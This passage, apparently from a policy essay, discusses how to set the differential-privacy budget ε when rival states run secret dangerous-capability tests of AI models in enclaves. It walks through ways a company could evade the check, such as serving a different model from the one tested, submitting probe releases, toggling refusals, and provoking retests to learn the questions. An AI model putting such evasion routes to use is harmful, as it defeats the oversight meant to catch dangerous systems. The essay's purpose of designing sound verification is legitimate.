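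The rule requires proof of which model the company has deployed. The test owner never sees the weights, so the owner can't compare them with the product. The enclave can publish the tested model's fingerprint, but the company would also have to prove that its servers run weights with the same fingerprint and the same instructions, perhaps by using enclaves there too. The company could store one model and serve another, so checking a file once isn't enough.

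Timing is also a problem, because a regulator usually wants to test a dangerous model before its release, when no deployed version exists. Even if the company registered the model's fingerprint and promised to release that model or nothing, it could submit a probe and then cancel the release. Counting cancelled releases against the company's quota would limit how often it could do this.

Even a genuine product can serve as a probe, because many companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A company could release one version that refuses questions about industrial controllers and a later one that answers them, and defend both as ordinary safety decisions. If the test has ten such questions and the later version gets them all right, its true score will be ten points higher. At ε = 1 for each release, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, so the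 change would be easy to see. The test owner could ask for versions without refusals, but those aren't the models the company has deployed.

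## Who sets epsilon and how rivals could agree on it

The test owner wants an ε small enough to keep the questions secret but large enough to keep the verdict useful. Its rival, the model owner, usually wants a large ε. An honest company wants this because noise can raise an alarm about a harmless model, and a company trying to learn the questions wants it because accurate scores reveal more. The test owner can't tell which motive is behind a request for accuracy.

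The test owner's motives are also hard to judge. A state that wants a rival's products withdrawn could cite secrecy to insist on a tiny ε, then benefit from the false alarms. A company that expects its model to score above the threshold may also support strict secrecy, because at ε = 0.1 a true score of 24 fails to trigger the alarm 32% of the time.

Both sides lose if a dangerous model goes unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, argues that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate. One of its examples is AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build.

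The test owner needs an upper limit on the total ε spent over the life of the test, and the model owner needs a minimum ε for each result. The test can then run at most as many times as the upper limit divided by that minimum.

### Who could decide

In the simplest arrangement, the test owner sets epsilon alone. Organisations that publish statistics often work this way. According to *Centering Policy and Practice* (Cummings and Sarathy, 2024), the people who manage the data are likely to set the total privacy budget and divide it among users.

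The best-known case of setting ε is the 2020 US census. Early writers on differential privacy had recommended an ε of 0.01 or 0.1, or sometimes ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 or 1.1). Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, report that the Census Bureau used the equivalent of 17.14 for the figures that states use to draw electoral districts. That value allows someone's odds to grow by a factor of up to about 28 million, although the Bureau spread the budget over a great many counts.

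Much of the opposition came from people who wanted accurate figures. As Cummings and Sarathy explain, American redistricting policies assume that census counts are exact down to the individual. The Bureau had also introduced deliberate errors into earlier censuses by swapping some records, but it couldn't reveal how, and users came to treat the figures as fact. Because the Bureau was open about the new budget, each group could also see that more accuracy for others could mean less for itself, which complicated the Bureau's discussions about how much of the budget to allocate to tribal communities.

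The census is an imperfect precedent for rivals choosing ε. The Bureau answered to its own country's public and laws, and most people who wanted accurate counts had no interest in identifying anyone. A foreign company that objects to the test owner's ε has no similar way to complain, so its main recourse is to stop submitting models.

The parties could instead write a value of epsilon into their agreement. This would give both sides certainty, but existing conventions don't help much in choosing the value, because negotiators could find respectable precedents for very different ones. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) notes that the inventors of differential privacy consider values up to 1 safe. Kazan and Reiter cite 8.6 for OnTheMap, a public data tool, and 14 for data that Apple collected from iPhones.

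No proposal for verifying an international AI agreement appears to name an ε. Baker and colleagues mention a rule that a model must score below an agreed level on a specific risk test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how states could test each other's models in enclaves, in a data centre that both trust, or with inspectors present. They worry that insecure hardware could leak information and that the tested model may not be the one in use. These problems come before the choice of ε, because adding noise to the score is pointless if the rival can steal the questions from the chip.

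An agreement that sets ε also needs to define what the value means. NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy claims in 2025 (Special Publication 800-226). Under these guidelines, a claim depends on ε and also on what counts as one record, whether the software is correct and how secure the data is. The guidelines are written for organisations that hold personal data and aren't binding, so they could help states draft an agreement but couldn't settle a dispute between them. Cummings and Sarathy describe a proposed public register of ε values that would also record how fast each organisation uses up its privacy budget and how much privacy loss it allows before retiring the data. Rivals could record the same details in an annex to their agreement.

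A joint technical body could choose ε, test that choice, and revise it as circumstances change. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, imagines a similar body, a jointly governed secretariat that checks records of chip use. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* argues that any ε above zero leaves some risk, so data holders must check the actual protection after a release. To check the protection of a secret test, the body could write a dummy test of the same length and structure, run it in the enclave, and pay a team to learn as much as possible from the noisy scores.

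A body with half its members from each side could easily deadlock, so the agreement would need a default, such as keeping the previous ε for a fixed period. Whichever side prefers the default would then have less reason to compromise.

The last candidate to set ε is a third party that runs the enclave. Beers and Toner describe OpenMined filling this role in the 2024 trial. Under the later procedure of Trask and colleagues, either party may host the enclave, which runs only code that both have approved. If ε is a number in that code, each side can veto it. The procedure also lets a party black out trade secrets in its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions. The lines that set ε and add the noise would have to stay visible.

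A third party is better suited to enforcing an agreed ε than to choosing one. A small nonprofit has no authority to tell two governments how much risk to accept, and a host that earns money from each run may favour an ε that encourages more runs.

Splitting the decision is probably the most workable arrangement. The agreement would state in ordinary terms the risks each side accepts, such as how confident a rival may become that a suspected question is on the test, and how often false alarms may occur. A joint body would convert these limits into ε for a test of a given length, and the enclave would enforce that value.

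### From odds to epsilon

Several researchers have worked out how to do such a conversion, though for a single organisation that holds data about people.

*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) derives ε from a limit, set by the data holder, on how much a release may multiply the odds an adversary assigns to a secret. The limit can vary with the adversary's initial odds, because a large increase matters less if the odds started out very low. The method calculates the largest ε that respects the limit for each starting point, then uses the smallest of these values.

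If the odds may grow by a factor of B, their formula is ε = ½ ln B. The ½ arises because they define neighbouring datasets as those that differ by the addition or removal of one person. Changing a person's record then takes two steps, a removal and an addition, and each can multiply the odds by e^ε. Here, neighbouring tests already differ by the replacement of one item, so the formula becomes

ε = ln B.

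In an example based on a study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants, the strictest limit allows the odds to double. This gives ε = 0.35 under their definition and 0.69 under ours.

The drafters of an agreement could easily confuse the add-or-remove definition with the replacement definition. The confusion is harmless for a single score, because adding, removing or replacing an item changes the number of correct answers by at most one. But if the enclave releases topic scores, one replacement can change two of them. A state that had accepted ε = 1.1 under the add-or-remove definition would then allow the odds to grow ninefold, so a rival's belief could rise from 50% to 90%, rather than to the 75% the state may have thought it had agreed to.

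Kazan and Reiter use probabilities, which may be easier to negotiate over than odds. The data holder draws up a risk profile, a list of the highest final belief it will accept for each starting belief. A flat rule, such as "no belief may more than double", is a poor profile because it would force ε down to 0.69 to stop a one-in-a-million suspicion from becoming two-in-a-million, even though that change would harm nobody.

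Solving the earlier formula for the highest belief gives the largest ε that keeps a belief of p from rising above a:

ε = ln [ a(1 − p) / (p(1 − a)) ].

The table shows a risk profile that a test owner might choose.

| Starting belief | Highest belief the test owner accepts | ε this allows | Highest belief at ε = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2.40 | 2.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.35 | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 1.10 | 75% |
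| 90% | 97% | 1.28 | 96.4% |

The third row gives the smallest ε, so it sets the limit. A test owner who was sure that the rival had no good guesses could drop that row, and if only the 1% row remained, ε could more than double. But the owner would risk underestimating the rival's intelligence service.

Neither paper's method for calculating ε requires access to the confidential data, so a joint body could do the calculation for rivals without seeing any test questions.

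Some of the other assumptions are harder to meet. Both papers assume that learning about one record wouldn't change the adversary's beliefs about the rest. Pathiraja and Reiter warn that this can fail in a small dataset if the adversary knows a total. A 40-item test with a published number of questions per topic is such a dataset. If a rival knows there are exactly ten biology questions and confirms one, only nine places remain for any others. Questions written from a shared template are a more serious problem, as explained in the previous section.

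Both papers also assume that what the adversary believes about the noise is correct. Kazan and Reiter say that this assumption rules out an adversary who exploits rounding errors in the software to learn how much noise it added. A rival that tampered with the noise draw would also violate the assumption.

The most doubtful assumption is that the stated limits are sincere. A statistics agency has little reason to lie to itself about how much risk it will accept, but a test owner bargaining with a rival may claim that even 55% is intolerable, either as an opening bid or to make the alarm unreliable. No one can detect this exaggeration from the mathematics.

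### Putting a price on secrecy

Economists might try to get around insincere claims by asking what each side would pay. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, model a researcher who pays people to take part in a study. Let E be the cost a person expects from privacy-related harm even if they stay out of the study. Joining can raise this cost to at most e^ε × E, so the person should accept a payment of

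(e^ε − 1) × E.

The researcher has a fixed budget and a target accuracy. A larger ε makes the result more accurate but raises the payment to each person. Adding participants also improves accuracy, but they must be paid too. The acceptable values of ε are those that meet both the budget and the accuracy target.

Sometimes no value of ε works. In one example, a researcher has $30,000 and wants to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The participants are smokers who fear that their insurer will find out that they smoke and charge them $1,274 more. If they think there is a 20% chance of this even without the study, their expected cost without it, E, is about $255, but the researcher can afford the study only if E is at most about $182.

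To apply the same calculation to a secret test, suppose an exposed question costs $100,000 to replace and there is a 10% chance that the rival will discover it by other means. E is then $10,000. At a total of ε = ln 3, e^ε − 1 is 2, so the model owner would owe at most $20,000 per question, or $800,000 for the whole test.

Hsu and colleagues also find that a private study can be more accurate than an unprotected one on the same budget, because people who face less risk accept smaller payments and the researcher can recruit more of them. Privacy might improve the accuracy of capability tests in a similar way. A government that trusts the protection may be willing to contribute questions it would otherwise have withheld, and a longer test needs less noise relative to its length.

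But Hsu and colleagues' economic model fits rivals badly. In a study, the researcher wants the result and the participants bear the risk, so the researcher can pay them for it. Between rivals, the test owner both wants the result and bears the risk. The model owner can't check the test owner's estimate of E, and a government would struggle to put a price on a hazardous question about weapons. Hsu and colleagues suggest that laws could define which harms a study is liable for, but two rival states have no shared legislature to pass such laws.

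Another approach is to choose the ε that is best for society as a whole. John Abowd and Ian Schmutte proposed this for official statistics in 2019, in a paper that Cummings and Sarathy list among the economic work on choosing privacy budgets. Abowd and Schmutte treat accurate statistics and privacy as goods that everyone shares. The best ε is the one at which a little more accuracy is worth exactly as much to society as the privacy lost to get it.

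Setting epsilon this way requires someone who can add up the gains and losses of everyone affected. Rivals have no one in that role, and they wouldn't agree on which gains and losses to count. If a leaked question helps the model owner as much as it hurts the test owner, a neutral planner would count no net loss, which no test owner would accept. The approach works better for dangers that threaten both sides. Both would count it as a loss if the test missed a model that helps terrorists make a virus, so they may find it easier to agree on an acceptable rate of missed dangers than on the value of a secret.

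### A worked bargain

Suppose the two sides set prices aside and state their limits for the 40-item test. The test owner will let the model owner's belief that a suspected question is on the test rise from 50% to at most 75%. This raises the odds from 1 to at most 3, so the total ε can be at most ln 3, or about 1.10.

The model owner will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm for a model with a true score of 15, five items below the line. The formula for wrong verdicts given earlier then requires a⁵/(1 + a) to be at most 0.05, where a = e^−ε, so ε must be at least 0.505 for each submission. The test owner gets the same protection against missed dangers, because a model with a true score of 24 also has a 5% chance of not triggering the alarm.

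Since the ε values add up, two submissions use 1.01 and fit within the budget, but a third would bring the total to about 1.52 and exceed it. Testing 27 versions, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, would require a total ε of 13.6.

A longer test helps a great deal. On a test with 120 items and an alarm line of 60, the same margin of 12.5 percentage points is 15 items, and each submission needs an ε of only 0.159, so six submissions fit within the total budget of ln 3. The table shows the chance of a false alarm at this margin when the whole budget is divided equally among the submissions.

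| Submissions | ε for each | False alarms with 40 items | False alarms with 120 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.3% | practically never |
| 2 | 0.55 | 4.1% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 21.8% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.16 | 24.6% | 5.1% |

If the model owner insists on a third submission with the short test, one side has to concede something. The test owner could raise the ceiling on belief from 75% to 82%, or the model owner could accept false alarms 9.5% of the time instead of 5%.

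They could also keep both limits and raise the alarm line from 20 to 22. With three submissions, the false-alarm rate would be 4.6%. But a model with a true score of 24 would fail to trigger the alarm 20% of the time, so both countries would face more danger. Negotiators may find this option tempting because neither side has to make a visible concession.

The alternative is to write 80 more questions. This takes money and experts' time, but it is the only one of these changes that makes the verdict more reliable without exposing any question further. A model owner might offer to pay for it, but the test owner could not reasonably let them choose the writers.

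### The test-ban talks of 1963

Rivals have haggled over such numbers before. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley explains that seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed inspections, but inspectors could also spy. He argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should live with, and that neither came from a technical expert.

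The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the number of inspections was only one of the disagreements. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

An agreement on ε could fail in the same way, by leaving out any models or topics the parties can't agree how to test. In 1963, an extra inspection gave more assurance but also more chances to spy. Under a fixed total ε, however, an extra submission doesn't change the limit on what the rival can learn, and it makes every result less reliable, so a side that pushes for more tests may get less assurance. With 40 items, going from three submissions to seven raises the false-alarm rate from 9.5% to 24.6%.

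In 1963, the country that received the inspectors feared espionage, but in an enclave test the score mainly exposes the inspecting side's secrets. A test owner who demands more inspections therefore puts their own test questions at risk, which should moderate their demands.

Daley expects verification of AI agreements to suffer from a vicious circle. As tools for analysing data improve, a country has more to fear from what a rival could infer from its records, so it releases less. The rival then becomes more uncertain and asks for more. The bound on a single question avoids part of this problem, because better analysis can't extract more from a noisy score than ε allows, even decades later. But a score can still reveal a test's subject, and Daley is right that even a well-designed cryptographic protocol can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

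### Tests of unequal length

Diplomats may be drawn to an equal ε for both sides because it sounds fair. Suppose country A has a 40-item test, country B has a 400-item test, and each tests the other's models. Both use ε = 0.505 per submission and set the alarm line at half the items.

A harmless model from B that scores 12.5 percentage points below the line is five items below it on A's test, and sets off a false alarm 5% of the time. A similar model from A is 50 items below the line on B's test, and almost never sets off a false alarm, so nearly all the false alarms fall on B's companies. A's short test also misses some of B's dangerous models, while B's long test misses hardly any of A's, so A is exposed to nearly all the missed dangers.

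Each question that becomes known also hurts A more than B. Knowing five questions is enough to bring our model below the line on A's test, whereas the owner of a model with 240 correct answers on B's test would need to know 41.

The parties could set equal risks instead of an equal ε. The table applies the terms of the worked bargain to both tests.

| | A's test (40 items) | B's test (400 items) |
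|---|---|---|
| ε needed for each submission | 0.505 | 0.047 |
| Submissions within a total of ln 3 | 2 | 23 |
| Highest belief after two submissions, starting from 50% | 73% | 52% |

With the same ceiling on belief and the same error rates, B may test A's models 23 times while A may test B's only twice. A would probably object. Limiting both sides to two submissions would protect B's questions much better than A's. As long as the tests differ in length, the parties can't have equal secrecy, equal accuracy and an equal number of submissions all at once, so they have to decide which inequality they mind least.

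Risk-based terms reward a country for writing more questions, which is helpful because longer tests produce better verdicts. But they also reward padding. B could turn 40 ideas into 400 slightly different questions, which would reduce the privacy noise relative to the score without revealing much more about the model's ability.

A can't inspect B's questions to check whether they are really different. The parties could let a few experts from neutral countries read a sample and report only whether they are, but B would then have to trust those experts with some of its secrets. Daley similarly suggests settling disputed technical evidence with a jointly trusted panel that keeps its methods confidential but publishes its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

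### When one side disputes a result

Suppose the parties have agreed on two submissions at ε = 0.55, and the enclave announces a score of 21 for a company's model. The company says the alarm is only noise, which could be true. If every true score was equally likely beforehand, the true score has a 21% chance of being 19 or lower. That chance would be 37% for an announced score of 20 and 4% for an announced score of 24.

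A test owner can use the same excuse in reverse. When the enclave reports a score of 18, there is a 21% chance that the model's true score is 20 or higher, so a suspicious government could demand action despite the verdict.

The parties can't settle such arguments by calculating the probability that an alarm was false more carefully, because the answer depends on what each believed beforehand. A company confident in its safety training will expect low scores and conclude that the alarm was probably false, while its rival will expect high scores and disagree. The agreement should therefore make the announced verdict final and state that a known share of verdicts will be wrong.

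This won't prevent political attacks on the test. Daley describes how American opponents of a complete nuclear test ban used a real technical problem, which was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how well this would work in practice. The opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with ε. Without misstating either figure, they could cite the 4% miss rate as proof that the test doesn't work, or the 75% ceiling as proof that it gives away secrets.

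Daley recommends that rivals test the technology together before their negotiating positions become fixed. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades working on methods that the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty later adopted. Joint trials of a noisy alarm could be much quicker, since the parties can simulate thousands of verdicts on a public test in an afternoon. Negotiators who had seen the alarm give the wrong verdict 4% of the time would find it harder to claim later that the error rate surprised them.

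A retest is the most natural response to a disputed alarm, but it requires an exception to the rule that an identical model gets its stored score back. It would also need fresh noise and draw on the privacy budget a second time. Under this agreement, it would use the only other submission.

If an alarm counts only when a retest confirms it, the false-alarm rate for a model with a true score of 15 falls from 4.1% to 0.2%. But the miss rate for a model with a true score of 24 rises from 4.1% to 8%, because either test can miss it. Using the whole privacy budget on a single run at ε = 1.10 would have made both rates 0.3%. Parties who expect to dispute most alarms should therefore use the budget for one accurate result at the start.

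A right to retests that don't count towards the agreed total would be worse still. Every company with an alarm would use it, and a company that wanted to learn the test questions could provoke alarms on purpose to get more scores. All retests therefore have to count, whoever asks for them.

Complaints about how the enclave produced the result are easier to handle. If a company suspects that someone rigged the noise, the parties can check the enclave's signed fingerprint and the procedure for the joint seeds without releasing another score.

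Evidence from outside the test can help with complaints about the result itself, and it uses none of the privacy budget because it reveals nothing about the questions. Baker and colleagues recommend several independent ways to check compliance, including staff interviews and whistleblower protection. Scher and Thiergart point out that a model's abilities are often visible once it is widely used. Such evidence may be slow or incomplete.

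The consequences of an alarm should also reflect its error rate. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. But if the alarm is noisy, a company's government could easily block every penalty by blaming the noise. A short, automatic pause in the model's release would avoid this, and a company can survive an occasional undeserved pause. Harsher measures, such as the loss of market access, could still require joint approval and evidence beyond the score.
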